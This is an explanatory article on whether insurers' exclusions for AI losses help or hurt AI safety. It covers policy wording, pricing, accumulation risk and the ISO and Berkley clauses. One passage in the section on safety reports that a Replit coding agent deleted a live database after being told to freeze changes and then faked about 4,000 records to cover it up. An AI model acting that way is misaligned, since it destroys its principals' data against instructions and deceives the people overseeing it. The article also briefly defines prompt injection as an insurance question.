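# Would insurance exclusions for AI risks help or hurt AI safety?

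## What does it mean to exclude AI from an insurance policy?

An exclusion is a clause that removes a stated kind of loss from an insurance policy's coverage. Businesses insure themselves against the cost of lawsuits and other losses, and since 2025 a growing number of insurers have written exclusions for losses that involve artificial intelligence. Observers disagree about whether these exclusions will make AI safer.

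In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that Moffatt could fly first and apply for the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy, stated on the website's bereavement page, did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused the refund. Moffatt sued. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages. Air Canada had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and treated the chatbot as part of the website.

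Insurance played no part in the decision, and no airline would file a claim over C$812. But a chatbot can repeat one mistake to thousands of customers, and even a single error can be expensive. *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein, 2025) describes how Wolf River Electric, a solar-panel installer, sued Google for $110 million. The firm blamed lost sales on AI-generated search text that wrongly stated that a state attorney general was suing it. Suppose a company's chatbot misinforms a customer, the customer sues for a few hundred thousand dollars, and the company files a claim with its insurer.

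### Three possible answers

The policy may include affirmative AI coverage, which names AI-related losses and states when the insurer pays for them. Even then, the insurer might not pay for this loss. Armilla, a firm that sells AI cover through the Lloyd's of London market, told the Financial Times that its policy pays out when a bot has "performed below initial expectations", for instance when its error rate climbs from 5 to 15 percent, according to The Stack's *You've put AI everywhere but can you insure against AI going wrong?* That policy probably would not cover one wrong answer to one customer.

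More often, the policy does not mention AI. Insurers call this silent AI coverage, after the "silent cyber" problem of a decade ago, and Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) finds it across professional indemnity, public liability, cyber and directors' policies. An insurer can't refuse a claim just because the policy doesn't mention AI. The law firm Jones Day, which advises policyholders, argues in *AEye on Coverage* (2026) that many AI losses are traditional risks involving new technology, and that existing policies may already cover them. For example, a customer misled by a chatbot has much the same complaint as one misled by a clerk. The *Glossary of Insurance Terms* of the NAIC, the association of American state insurance regulators, describes comprehensive general liability insurance as covering all business liabilities unless the contract specifically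 excludes them.

When an insurance policy doesn't mention AI, it can be unclear whether the policy covers some losses involving AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads. When the insurer and the customer signed a cyber policy, they didn't settle whether this counts as "unauthorized access" to a computer system. In most cases, the insurer also didn't consider AI when setting the price.

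The last possibility is an exclusion. Insurers usually add one by endorsement, a document attached to the policy that overrides its main text. Some exclusions remove much more coverage than others, depending on their wording. None of them changes the customer's rights against the company, so Air Canada would have owed Moffatt the same C$812 with or without insurance. But when an exclusion applies, the company has to pay the debt itself, and sometimes it can't.

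Leung and colleagues used insurers' public statements to classify how 26 insurance products and exclusion forms treat 55 kinds of AI failure and attack. They found a position for 461 of the pairings, and coded 52.7 percent of these as affirmative, 27.5 percent as silent and 19.7 percent as excluded. The affirmative share is an upper bound, because they accepted marketing pages as evidence of cover, and a product with a handful of buyers counts for as much as a standard policy.

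*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that more than 90 percent of the money insurers had at risk from AI agents (systems that plan and act with little human oversight) was in silent coverage as of March 2026. The figure is best treated as rough, because Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance and has an interest in a large figure.

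### What a policy pays, and for what

A company pays its insurer a premium, usually set for a year. The limit is the most the insurer will pay, and a sublimit is a lower limit on one kind of loss. The deductible is the part of a loss that the company pays before the insurer pays anything.

A sublimit can have nearly the same effect as an exclusion. The Stack mentions a $5 million policy with a $25,000 sublimit for AI. Suppose the chatbot's mistake costs the company $400,000 and the deductible is $10,000. Without the sublimit, the insurer pays $390,000. With it, the insurer pays at most $25,000 and the company pays at least $375,000, though it can still truthfully tell its customers that it has AI cover.

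Liability insurance typically pays for lawyers as well as damages. Many policies also give the insurer a duty to defend, which means it must provide a defence against any suit that the policy might cover if the allegations were true, even if the suit turns out to be groundless. If the company wins in court, that defence is the main benefit it gets from the policy in that suit. An exclusion that clearly applies to a claim removes cover for both the defence and any damages.

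Insurers buy reinsurance, which passes part of their losses to other insurers. This lets them sell larger policies and survive a bad year. If its reinsurers won't cover AI losses, an insurer has to bear them alone or stop covering them.

Which policy a claim belongs under is a separate matter. Businesses tend to hold several, and four come up constantly in the debate over AI:

- Commercial general liability, the standard business policy, pays when a company injures other people, damages their property or does them certain other harms such as defamation.
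- Errors-and-omissions insurance, which the British call professional indemnity, pays for losses that others suffer through mistakes in the company's professional services.
- Directors-and-officers insurance pays when someone sues a company's leaders over the way they ran it, for example over misleading statements to investors.
- Cyber insurance pays for the costs of data breaches, ransomware and network outages.

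Moffatt lost only money, so a claim like that fits errors-and-omissions cover better than general liability. Wolf River's complaint, about a false statement that hurt its reputation, looks more like defamation. Leung and colleagues add less obvious cases. An invented citation in a court filing may be professional negligence, and a faked video of an executive ordering a payment may be a crime loss or a cyber incident. A company with an AI exclusion in one policy may therefore still have cover under another, at least until that policy's insurer adds its own exclusion.

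### How insurance changes behaviour

Moral hazard is the weaker incentive to avoid a loss when someone else will pay for it. For example, a traveller with a full damage waiver on a rental car will park it in a tight space that he would avoid with his own car. Deductibles exist partly to counter this by making the customer pay part of each loss.

Adverse selection is the tendency of the riskiest customers to be the most eager to buy insurance when the insurer can't tell them from safer ones. Someone who knows she needs two crowns has more reason to buy dental insurance than someone with healthy teeth. If the insurer charges both the same, people with healthy teeth drop out, the remaining customers are riskier on average, and the insurer has to raise the price. An insurer that never asks about chatbots has this problem with AI because it charges a company that tests its chatbot every week the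 same as one that has never tested it.

A person or company is judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay for all the harm it may be liable for. If a driver with no savings cripples a pedestrian, a court can award the pedestrian $300,000, but she will collect almost none of it. American states responded to this problem with financial responsibility laws, which, according to the NAIC glossary, require motorists to show that they can pay for the losses they cause. The threat of a lawsuit also does less to deter a judgment-proof driver, because he cannot lose more than he has. For the same reason, if a small company with little in the bank loses its insurance, it may pay only part of what the insurer would have covered, leaving the person it hurt to bear the rest.

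Insurers can discourage carelessness by charging careless customers more, requiring precautions as a condition of cover, sending inspectors or refusing to insure them. Scholars call the resulting reduction in harm regulation by insurance. A common example, which Trout and colleagues use, is Underwriters Laboratories, which American property insurers founded in 1894 to test electrical equipment for fire hazards. An exclusion removes moral hazard for the losses it covers, because the customer has to bear them, but it also removes the insurer's reason to inspect for those risks.

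### Safety of what, and through whom

"AI safety" has two meanings in this debate, and writers conflate them. One is deployment safety, the reliability and security of AI systems in ordinary use. Air Canada's chatbot failed in this sense. So did a coding agent from the software company Replit, which, according to Trout and colleagues, deleted a live database after being told to freeze all changes and then faked about 4,000 records to cover it up.

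Catastrophic-risk safety means preventing very large harms from the most capable models, such as help with biological weapons, the collapse of critical infrastructure or humans losing control of an AI system. Trout and colleagues call such events "societal-scale", with losses above $50 billion as a rule of thumb, and consider them almost uninsurable by private companies. (Insurers use "catastrophic" for much smaller events, from the hundreds of millions of dollars up.) Progress on one kind of safety doesn't necessarily bring progress on the other. A retailer that loses its AI cover may well test its chatbot more thoroughly, but it can't control whether the underlying model could help somebody make a pathogen.

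The retailer in that example is a deployer, meaning it uses an AI model in its business or products. A developer builds the model. Deployers decide which tasks to give AI and how closely to supervise it, while developers decide how to train and test the model and what to promise their customers. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, notes in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) that developers' contracts cap their liability, which passes the remaining risk to deployers and then to consumers.

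Insurers choose whether to price AI risk, attach conditions to it or decline to cover it. People injured by AI have no say in that choice. They usually have no part in the insurance contract and may never see it, though its terms can affect whether they get paid.

### The dispute

Riedenstein, a researcher at the Center for European Policy Analysis, argues that exclusions help. Research institutes have urged companies for years to test their AI systems and let outsiders check them, with only marginal success. An exclusion leaves a company to pay for its chatbot's mistakes, which gives it a financial reason to follow that advice. Riedenstein expects AI adoption to slow for a while and clearer safety standards to follow, though she accepts that insurers cannot entirely replace regulators. She cites cyber insurance as a precedent, because nervous insurers in the 2010s helped make multi-factor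 authentication (a second proof of identity at login) routine.

The cyber insurance precedent seems to support a narrower conclusion. Cyber insurers got companies to take precautions largely by making them a condition of cover, which requires an insurer who is still willing to sell. A simpler argument, which doesn't need the precedent, is that silent coverage pays for a company's AI mistakes without requiring anything of the company, so removing it makes the company bear that cost again. Whether companies then take more care, and which ones do, is partly an economic question and partly an empirical one.

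CSIS argues that exclusions hurt. It says insurers are "regulating by withdrawal": an insurer that refuses to cover AI losses at any price sets no standards for its customers to meet. CSIS also argues that many businesses are effectively prohibited from doing what they cannot insure, and it expects exclusions to slow AI adoption in the United States. It considers the slowdown a harm because it worries about American competitiveness, with China using insurance policy to speed adoption up. Someone who thinks companies are deploying AI recklessly could consider the same slowdown a benefit. The objections that bear most directly on safety are that insurers would no longer oversee how customers use AI and that injured people might go uncompensated.

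Others want to end the ambiguity by covering AI explicitly instead of excluding it. Trout and colleagues find four faults in silent coverage: the insurer has not priced the risk, neither side can be certain what the policy covers, nobody can see how much exposure has built up, and nobody learns from the losses. They concede that exclusions fix the first two faults, and call exclusions "a healthy market correction". But they think the other two would remain, and describe exclusions as "a market exit, with no clear path to re-entry". They argue that explicit, properly priced cover would give insurers the data and the motive to make AI agents more reliable.

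AIUC would profit from that outcome, and several co-authors work for insurers or brokers. But an essay on the OECD's AI policy blog, *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, also supports the idea. It proposes that insurers require AI risk management as a condition of full cover, as they already require security controls for cyber policies.

Much of the disagreement about exclusions depends on what they are compared with. They can seem to impose discipline when the alternative is silent coverage, which comes with no requirements for managing AI risk. Compared with explicit cover that has conditions attached, they look more like insurers giving up their responsibility, but little such cover is available yet. Trout and colleagues report standalone AI policies with limits of up to $50 million, one or two orders of magnitude below what they expect the largest deployments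 to need, and describe the products as expensive, scarce and often narrow.

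## Why do insurers want to exclude AI losses?

Insurers give four main reasons for excluding AI losses. They never charged premiums for these losses, they have little data on what the losses cost, they can't see how their customers use AI, and one faulty model could bring claims from thousands of customers at once. All four problems are real, but insurers can address most of them with milder measures. Simultaneous claims are the hardest to handle without a total exclusion.

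### Losses that nobody priced

An insurer sets its premiums largely from past claims. Suppose it insures a group of professional firms, expects $8 million in claims next year and charges them $10 million in total. The firms then adopt chatbots, whose mistakes add $3 million in claims. The insurer pays out $11 million and loses $1 million, before counting its own expenses. If its policies don't mention AI, it will struggle to refuse the claims caused by chatbots.

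In February, Lockton Re (2026), the reinsurance arm of the insurance broker Lockton, published *Ready or Not*, a report written with Armilla. According to the trade magazine Carrier Management (2026), the report found that commercial general liability insurers do not currently model or price AI risks, or consider them when deciding whether to insure a customer and on what terms. The report called for specific exclusions, like those for cyber risks.

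The age of the policies only partly explains this. Most business policies last a year, so insurers could have changed their prices at several renewals since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. But they base prices on past claims, and liability claims can take years to arrive.

One AI incident can also lead to claims on several policies. A guide for risk managers from Chubb, one of the world's largest insurers, lists six kinds of cover that an AI incident may trigger, including cyber, crime, directors-and-officers and general liability. An insurer that has sold a customer several of these may have to pay under more than one.

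Nobody knows how large the unpriced losses are, and they may be smaller than the sellers of AI cover suggest, because AI mistakes partly replace human ones. When a firm's chatbot answers questions about warranties, fewer clerks give wrong answers, and the firm's premium already accounts for the clerks' mistakes. The unpriced loss is only the amount by which the chatbot's mistakes cost more than the clerks' did. If they cost less, the insurer pays out less than it priced for.

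The firms that warn insurers about hidden exposure to AI losses also warn customers that their policies may not cover such losses. Lockton Re and Armilla describe a customer-service chatbot that makes incorrect warranty promises without being hacked, and argue that the resulting loss can fall outside traditional cyber and liability cover. If they are right, the insurer isn't exposed to that loss. Old policies may well cover some AI losses but not others, but Armilla gains from both warnings because it sells cover to customers whose policies exclude AI losses and to customers who fear a gap.

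Underwriters themselves seemed fairly calm in mid-2025. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the Lloyd's market, collected 144 responses to a survey on AI losses, 94 percent of them from underwriters. It scored four scenarios out of 25 by multiplying a rating for how plausible the loss was by a rating for its size:

| Scenario | Score out of 25 |
|---|---|
| AI gives a professional firm's clients wrong advice | 10.72 |
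| An AI malfunction takes a company's systems offline | 9.82 |
| A self-driving car's error injures a passenger | 8.19 |
| A product that AI designed or made causes harm and a recall | 4.57 |

The association concluded that underwriters had "only a modest degree of concern", although in 86 percent of responses they predicted that customers would use more AI within two to three years. It also compared relying on AI for tax calculations or legal research to relying on junior staff for the same work, and suggested that the difference might be one of scale.

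However, the survey is weak evidence that AI losses would be manageable. No scenario drew more than 19 responses, and 58 percent of the responses about wrong professional advice put the possible loss at the policy's full limit. The association also asked only about the size of a single loss, as a share of a typical limit, and an underwriter who thinks one such loss is manageable may still worry about a thousand of them in the same month.

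### Too little data, and a moving target

To price a risk, insurers usually count how often it has caused losses and how much those losses cost. They have little of this data for AI, so they often cite lawsuits instead. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Testudo, which sells AI liability insurance, reported that American lawsuits over generative AI grew 978 percent from 2021 to 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). CSIS cites the same figure from Testudo's data and adds that the lawsuits grew 137 percent from 2024 to 2025.

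These percentages are less alarming than they look because they start from a low base. Growth of 978 percent means nearly eleven times as many lawsuits as in 2021, when ChatGPT did not yet exist and there was little generative AI to sue over. Captive.com's *Gallagher Re: AI Liability Emerging as New Risk Category for Insurance Industry* puts the number of active cases involving AI and machine learning at more than 200, citing another of the broker's reports. A large car insurer handles more claims than that in a day. A lawsuit also isn't necessarily an insured loss. The suits that CSIS mentions include copyright claims against OpenAI by the *New York Times* and a group of authors, which are little help in estimating what a dentist's chatbot will cost an insurer.

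The sums vary enormously too. Air Canada had to pay C$812 for its chatbot's mistake, while Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a suit by authors over pirated copies of their books. An underwriter couldn't use the average of the two to price a policy. But they are different kinds of loss, because a business that only uses a chatbot, as Air Canada did, doesn't collect millions of books to train it. The policy limit also caps the insurer's loss on such a business. An insurer that sells it $1 million of cover pays at most that amount, though some policies pay legal costs on top of the limit.

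Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that every new risk lacks loss data, so its absence is no guide to how well insurers will eventually price the risk. (He works for AIUC, but says he finished the underlying research before joining.) His best example is nuclear power. American insurers had very few accidents to learn from, yet by the 1970s they estimated one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be the right order of magnitude. The latest government report at the time had estimated one per 20,000 years.

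Trout also points out that AI is far cheaper to test than a reactor. An insurer can have people attack a customer's live system to find its faults (red-teaming). Suppose testers put 10,000 questions to a retailer's chatbot and it gets ten wrong, an error rate of 0.1 percent. If 200,000 shoppers each ask it one question a year and a wrong answer costs $50 on average, the insurer can expect about 200 errors and $10,000 in losses a year. Trout and colleagues propose using test scores this way in place of the loss records that insurers lack.

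This works best for small, common mistakes. Even if the chatbot had answered all 10,000 questions correctly, the testers could be 95 percent confident only that its error rate was below about 3 in 10,000. They would have learned almost nothing about a failure that happens once in ten million conversations and costs $5 million.

Insurers also need access to AI systems to price their risks. In Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*, the broker worries that without independent access, insurers will add a margin for uncertainty to everyone's premium. Gallagher Re wants testers to use realistic and hostile inputs, and to repeat the tests when a model changes. The industry doesn't appear to have settled on a method. One of the broker's executives, quoted in The Royal Gazette, wondered whether underwriters should look at lawsuits or "actually plug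 into people's AI systems and stress-test them".

Trout thinks the speed of change is a better reason to worry than the lack of data, and this seems right. He and his colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete unaided doubles roughly every four months, or about three times during a one-year policy. A customer whose agent can handle a one-hour task in January might have one that can handle an eight-hour task a year later, and the insurer's test results would describe a system the customer no longer uses. Insurers usually approach a new risk by offering low limits and raising them as claims come in. Trout and colleagues expect this to fail for AI agents because the claims data will always be out of date.

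When a risk changes quickly, insurers have good reason to write shorter policies or to test again during the year. They have reason to exclude the risk if the testing costs more than the customer would pay for the cover.

### What insurers cannot see

Underwriters often don't know whether a customer uses AI. Many respondents to the Lloyd's Market Association's survey found its questions difficult, partly because insurers are "remote" from their customers' use of AI. CSIS considers this lack of information the most fundamental obstacle to insuring AI, because insurers can't price moral hazard or adverse selection if they can't see a company's models, uses and safeguards.

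Insurers can assess a company's cyber risk more easily than its AI risk. Much of a company's security is visible from outside, and commercial scorecards rate it, but its AI mostly runs internally, so there is little public information about it. Tomo Asaka of the Japanese insurer Tokio Marine draws this contrast in a contribution to *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a report for the Geneva Association, whose members are the chief executives of insurance companies. The dangers also differ, since cyber insurance mainly concerns attackers from outside, while a chatbot can invent a refund policy without anybody attacking it.

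Although underwriters know little about how their customers use AI, only 18 percent of the responses to the Lloyd's survey called customers' management of AI risk inadequate. Trout and colleagues contrast this confidence with another survey, in which one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The questions were different, so the figures don't contradict each other. But underwriters who say they can't see what their customers are doing have little basis for thinking those customers manage AI risk well.

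Some of this ignorance is the insurers' own choice. The association says they currently collect little data on AI use when they underwrite, though adding a few questions to an application form is easy. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, of the law firm Slaughter and May, report that some underwriters have begun to ask for evidence of staff training, rules on acceptable use, and human review of AI output. Companies may exaggerate in their answers. Cyber insurers had the same problem, and Trout describes how they moved from annual questionnaires to continuous scans of customers' systems.

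Because insurers can't easily see their customers' AI risks, they have reason to ask questions, charge more when the answers are vague, and turn away companies that won't reply. An insurer that excludes AI for all its customers has no need to ask, so it won't learn more about the risk.

### Many losses from one cause

Accumulation risk is the risk that one cause produces losses for many policyholders at once. Hurricanes pose this risk, so a company that insures houses in Florida also wants customers in Ohio. Spreading customers across regions may not help with AI, because a hotel in Florida and a bank in Ohio may depend on the same provider. Three providers supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues.

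Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1 percent chance per year of a $1 million AI loss. On average, ten of them have a loss, and the insurer pays $10 million a year.

If the losses are independent, the actual cost stays fairly close to that average. The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average, is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) × $1 million, or about $3.1 million. The insurer pays more than $20 million in fewer than two years out of a thousand.

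Now suppose that all 1,000 customers use the same model, and that either all of them have a loss in a given year or none do. Each customer still has a 1 percent chance of a loss, and the expected cost is still $10 million a year. But the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The standard deviation is now about $99.5 million.

A premium equal to the average loss won't protect the insurer in this case. It would need a century of such premiums to pay for one bad year, and the bad year could come first. It has to have the money ready, and investors want a return for leaving money at risk. Suppose they want 5 percent a year:

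| | Independent losses | All fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Premiums to cover the average loss | $10 million | $10 million |
| Extra money the insurer holds | $15 million | $990 million |
| Yearly cost of holding it | $750,000 | $49.5 million |
| Total price per customer | $10,750 | $59,500 |

The choice of $15 million leaves the insurer short of money only about once in 64,000 years, and the table ignores the insurer's running costs. Few companies would pay almost $60,000 a year for $1 million of cover against a loss with a 1 percent chance.

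Accumulation also weakens the insurer's usual defence of choosing careful customers. A widely used model with corrupted training data can fail at many companies at once, however well each manages its own risks, according to Carrier Management's account of the Lockton Re report. Leung and colleagues quote Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, who told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a very large AI loss at one company but can't readily price an AI provider's mistake that creates "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". Leung and colleagues consider the concentration of customers on a few models the only new obstacle to insuring AI.

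It isn't clear how likely such a failure is. Actuarial Review's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink* reports that analysts at Guy Carpenter, a reinsurance broker, have argued that AI alone does not create the kind of single point of failure that usually worries catastrophe modelers. They do expect AI to make cyber incidents more frequent and more severe. Companies also use the same model for different tasks, with different instructions and checks, so a flaw that makes it invent legal citations would hurt law firms but not hotels.

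All the customers failing together is an extreme case, but an insurer can get into trouble with far fewer losses. If only a tenth of the customers in the example had losses at the same time, the insurer would owe $100 million, ten times its cost in an average year.

### Is generative AI insurable at all?

Insurance economists often judge a new risk by criteria from Berliner's *Limits of Insurability of Risks* (1982). Jia and colleagues applied nine of them to generative AI. The first five are actuarial, meaning they concern the losses and how well an insurer can estimate them. The other four concern the market, society and the law.

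| Criterion | An insurable risk | Generative AI, according to Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses happen by chance, at a predictable rate | Hard to judge without systematic testing |
| Maximum possible loss | The insurer can survive the worst case | Bad code, or failures in finance or health care, could cause huge losses |
| Average loss | An incident has a moderate cost | Fines and misinformation could make it high |
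| Loss frequency | Losses are common enough to estimate a rate | Little data now, but probably enough in the medium term |
| Information asymmetry | The customer knows little that the insurer doesn't | Insurers struggle to check systems and safeguards |
| Premium | Covers the insurer's costs, and customers can afford it | Uncertainty raises the price, especially for small firms |
| Coverage limits | High enough to be useful | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
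| Public policy | Cover fits society's values | Harmful or biased output may make some cover unacceptable |
| Law | Cover is legal and the rules are clear | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing |

CSIS reports that generative AI fails outright on three criteria for insurability: maximum possible loss, loss frequency and information asymmetry. Jia and colleagues also single out maximum possible loss and information asymmetry, but their third is average loss. They expect the problem with frequency to ease, because AI will in time cause enough losses for insurers to estimate a rate.

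They also call their ratings "inherently subjective", and some are debatable. They rate generative AI poorly on average loss because of possible disasters, such as large misinformation campaigns, rather than a record of claims. They complain that such records are scarce, so they can't really know that the average is high. They also object that generative AI's losses are correlated and that its uses are too varied to form a pool of similar customers. Variety does make pricing harder, but it should also make a single flaw less likely to affect everybody.

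But they regard older, predictive AI systems as relatively insurable because these do narrow tasks and have more measurable risks. A program that flags suspicious card payments would be an example. An insurer that excludes every kind of AI is therefore refusing some risks it could probably price.

Jia and colleagues do not recommend exclusion either. They urge insurers to try out products and learn from them "instead of waiting for perfect data". Trout and colleagues, who doubt that claims data can keep up with AI agents, would rely more on testing. Both groups have ties to firms that would profit from selling the cover. Still, a report for insurers' own chief executives finds serious obstacles to insuring generative AI but advises insurers to begin anyway.

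### Total exclusion, cap or carve-out

An insurer worried about shared models could exclude only their failures. In the example with 1,000 customers, suppose each customer's 1 percent risk is made up of a 0.9 percent chance of a failure that affects only that customer and a 0.1 percent chance of a failure in the model they all use. The insurer then has a 0.1 percent chance each year of losing about $1 billion. Excluding shared-model failures removes that risk and lowers the insurer's expected cost from $10 million to $9 million, while customers keep nine-tenths of their expected cover. Excluding all AI losses also removes that risk, but it leaves customers with no AI cover.

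Trout and colleagues recommend a carve-out of this kind for losses caused by AI model providers' failures, alongside explicit cover for other AI losses. But it is hard to tell whose failure caused a loss. When a chatbot invents a refund policy, the underlying model may be at fault, or the company may have given it poor instructions and never tested it. The company would have an incentive to blame itself, because its insurance covers its own mistakes, while the insurer would blame the model. An insurer could avoid some of these disputes by defining the excluded event by its reach, for example as a fault that hits a thousand companies in the same week, because reach would be easier to establish than cause.

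A cap is better suited to uncertainty about the size of each loss. With a $100,000 sublimit for AI, the worst year in the example would cost $100 million instead of $1 billion. Customers would still be covered for small mistakes, and the insurer would learn from their claims. But a customer with a $1 million loss would have to pay the other $900,000 itself.

Francis-Pike and colleagues also expect insurers to tighten their aggregation clauses, which determine whether related losses count as one claim or several. Suppose a chatbot makes the same false promise to 500 people, each of whom loses $2,000, and the company's policy has a $10,000 deductible per claim and a $1 million limit. If the losses count as one claim, the insurer pays $990,000. If they count as 500 claims, the insurer pays nothing, because each is below the deductible. When each loss is large, an insurer may prefer to treat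 them all as one claim, so that it pays no more than a single limit. But an aggregation clause applies within a single policy, so it can't stop a thousand policyholders from claiming at once.

The best argument for a total exclusion is that it is cheap. A bakery might pay a thousand dollars a year for liability insurance, which is less than an expert would charge to test its ordering chatbot. The insurer can instead add one standard clause to all its bakery policies for almost nothing. The argument is much weaker for a hospital or a bank, whose premiums could easily pay for an inspection.

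Insurers may also want to exclude AI losses because their competitors do. Jia and colleagues surveyed 600 people involved in buying business insurance and found that demand for AI cover was higher among companies that used generative AI often or had suffered severe failures with it. If most insurers exclude AI, these companies will look for insurers that don't. An insurer that was willing to cover ordinary AI mistakes at its old prices may then add an exclusion too, for fear of attracting too many high-risk customers (adverse selection).

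## What do the exclusions say, and how far have they spread?

Most of the debate concerns two wordings. The first, a set of short standard clauses for commercial general liability policies, applies only to generative AI. The second, a long clause from the insurer W. R. Berkley, applies to almost any AI. Insurers are allowed to use exclusions like these in nearly every American state, but nobody seems to have counted the policies that contain one, and courts do not appear to have ruled on what the exclusions mean.

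### The standard clauses

Most American insurers base their business policies on forms drafted by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* cites an estimate that about 82 percent of American property and casualty policies are based on ISO's forms. In July 2025 ISO published exclusions for generative AI, and since January 2026 insurers have been able to add them to general liability policies.

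A general liability policy has two main parts. Coverage A pays when the company injures people or damages their property. Coverage B pays for "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation and some invasions of privacy. ISO's three general liability forms remove different parts:

- CG 40 47 removes generative AI losses from both Coverage A and Coverage B.
- CG 40 48 removes them from Coverage B only.
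- CG 35 08 is for the separate policy that some businesses buy for harm caused by their products or finished work. It removes bodily injury and property damage.

The wording is otherwise almost the same. Under the text that PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reprints, the insurance does not apply to injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI. ISO's definition takes in any machine-learning model or system that learns from data and can produce "content or responses", such as text, images, audio, video or code. The clause has no exception for minor uses or for companies that test their systems carefully.

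ChatGPT clearly meets this definition, but some other systems are harder to classify. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes a badly calibrated AI vision system that passes an entire defective production run before anyone notices. Suppose the system learned from data and its only output is "pass" or "fail". An insurer could call that output a response. But the Big "I", an association of American insurance agents, distinguishes generative AI, which creates new content, from regular AI, which processes data and makes decisions (*Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*). Under that distinction, the vision system isn't generative, and the manufacturer keeps its cover.

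General liability policies don't normally pay for purely financial losses like Jake Moffatt's, so ISO's forms make little difference to whether such losses are covered. Berkley's clause can affect coverage for them much more.

### Berkley's "absolute" exclusion

Berkley introduced its clause in 2025 for directors-and-officers, errors-and-omissions and fiduciary policies, the last of which protect people who manage employee benefit plans. The clause removes cover for claims that arise from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence", no matter who used it. The full text appears in *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, a National Law Review article by Hunton Andrews Kurth, a law firm that advises policyholders.

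Berkley's definition of AI closely follows the OECD's. It includes any machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. This covers the factory's vision system, as well as many spam filters and credit-scoring models. Jia and colleagues considered older, predictive systems like these relatively insurable, but the clause applies equally to them and to chatbots.

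The clause then lists examples of what it excludes, among them:

- promises that a chatbot made, or allegedly made, to a customer;
- a failure to notice that someone else's message was produced with AI;
- inadequate AI policies or staff training, or a failure to have any;
- statements about the company's use of AI, or about the threat it faces from competitors' AI;
- violations of laws that regulate AI.

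The first item describes Moffatt's claim almost exactly. The second can apply to a company that uses no AI. If a scammer uses AI to clone a client's voice and persuades an accountant to send the client's money abroad, the client may sue the accountant for negligence. The accountant's insurer could then refuse to pay because the scammer used AI.

Hunton expects the earliest disputes to concern shareholder suits over "AI washing", or exaggerating what a company's AI can do. Leung and colleagues think AI exclusions change little here, because directors' policies already exclude deliberate misrepresentation. That seems to understate the change, because those policies usually apply their fraud exclusions only after a court has found fraud. Most shareholder suits settle before then, with the insurer paying the lawyers and much of the settlement. An insurer with Berkley's clause could refuse to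 pay as soon as the suit is filed.

Other insurers have written their own exclusions. Haynes Boone, a law firm that advises policyholders, quotes one from a real policy that removes coverage for claims "in any way involving" the policyholder's actual or alleged use of generative AI. This exclusion is narrower than Berkley's because it applies only to generative AI and only to the policyholder's own use of it. But it requires a much weaker connection between the claim and the AI than Berkley's does.

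### When AI played a small part

Suppose a contractor asks a chatbot how much bracing a scaffold needs. The chatbot's figure is too low, the foreman approves it, and the scaffold collapses. A subcontractor's employee is badly hurt and sues the contractor for $800,000. The chatbot supplied only one number, and the foreman could have corrected it.

That may be enough for the insurer to refuse the claim. *The New AI Coverage Fight*, a client alert from the law firm Shumaker, warns that "arising out of" is often broader than businesspeople expect, and that the insurer does not necessarily have to show that AI was the only cause. *What construction companies should know*, by the insurance broker Gallagher, likewise warns that CG 40 47 may apply when AI was just one contributing factor. Courts in some states ask whether the injury would have happened without the excluded cause. If the foreman would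 have worked out the right figure without AI, the injury would not have happened.

The phrase still requires some causal link. If the contractor had used the chatbot only to estimate the cost of paint, its insurer would struggle to connect that estimate to the scaffold claim. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, writes that a contractor who used AI for one estimate could lose cover for a later claim on that project. That is too broad unless the estimate had something to do with the claim. Rosanes also quotes Matt Levin of Trades Coverage, which sells insurance, who does say that the work done with AI has to contribute to the claim. An insurer whose clause contains the words "in any way involving" might still try to refuse the scaffold claim because of the paint estimate.

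The words "actual or alleged" matter mainly for the insurer's duty to defend, which usually depends on what the lawsuit alleges. If the worker's lawyer alleges that the contractor relied on AI, the exclusion may let the insurer refuse to pay for a defence, even if nobody at the company used it. A lawyer who hopes to collect from the insurer therefore has a reason to leave AI out of the complaint. That may secure a defence, but the insurer could still refuse to pay the damages if AI turns out to have been a cause.

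ISO's AI forms omit the words "actual or alleged", which could help policyholders. In the same batch, ISO released an assault exclusion that applies to "actual, alleged or threatened" assaults and explicitly includes negligent supervision. A contractor's lawyer could argue that ISO knew how to exclude allegations and poor supervision, and chose not to for AI. The insurer would probably reply that an injury caused by a badly supervised chatbot still arises out of generative AI.

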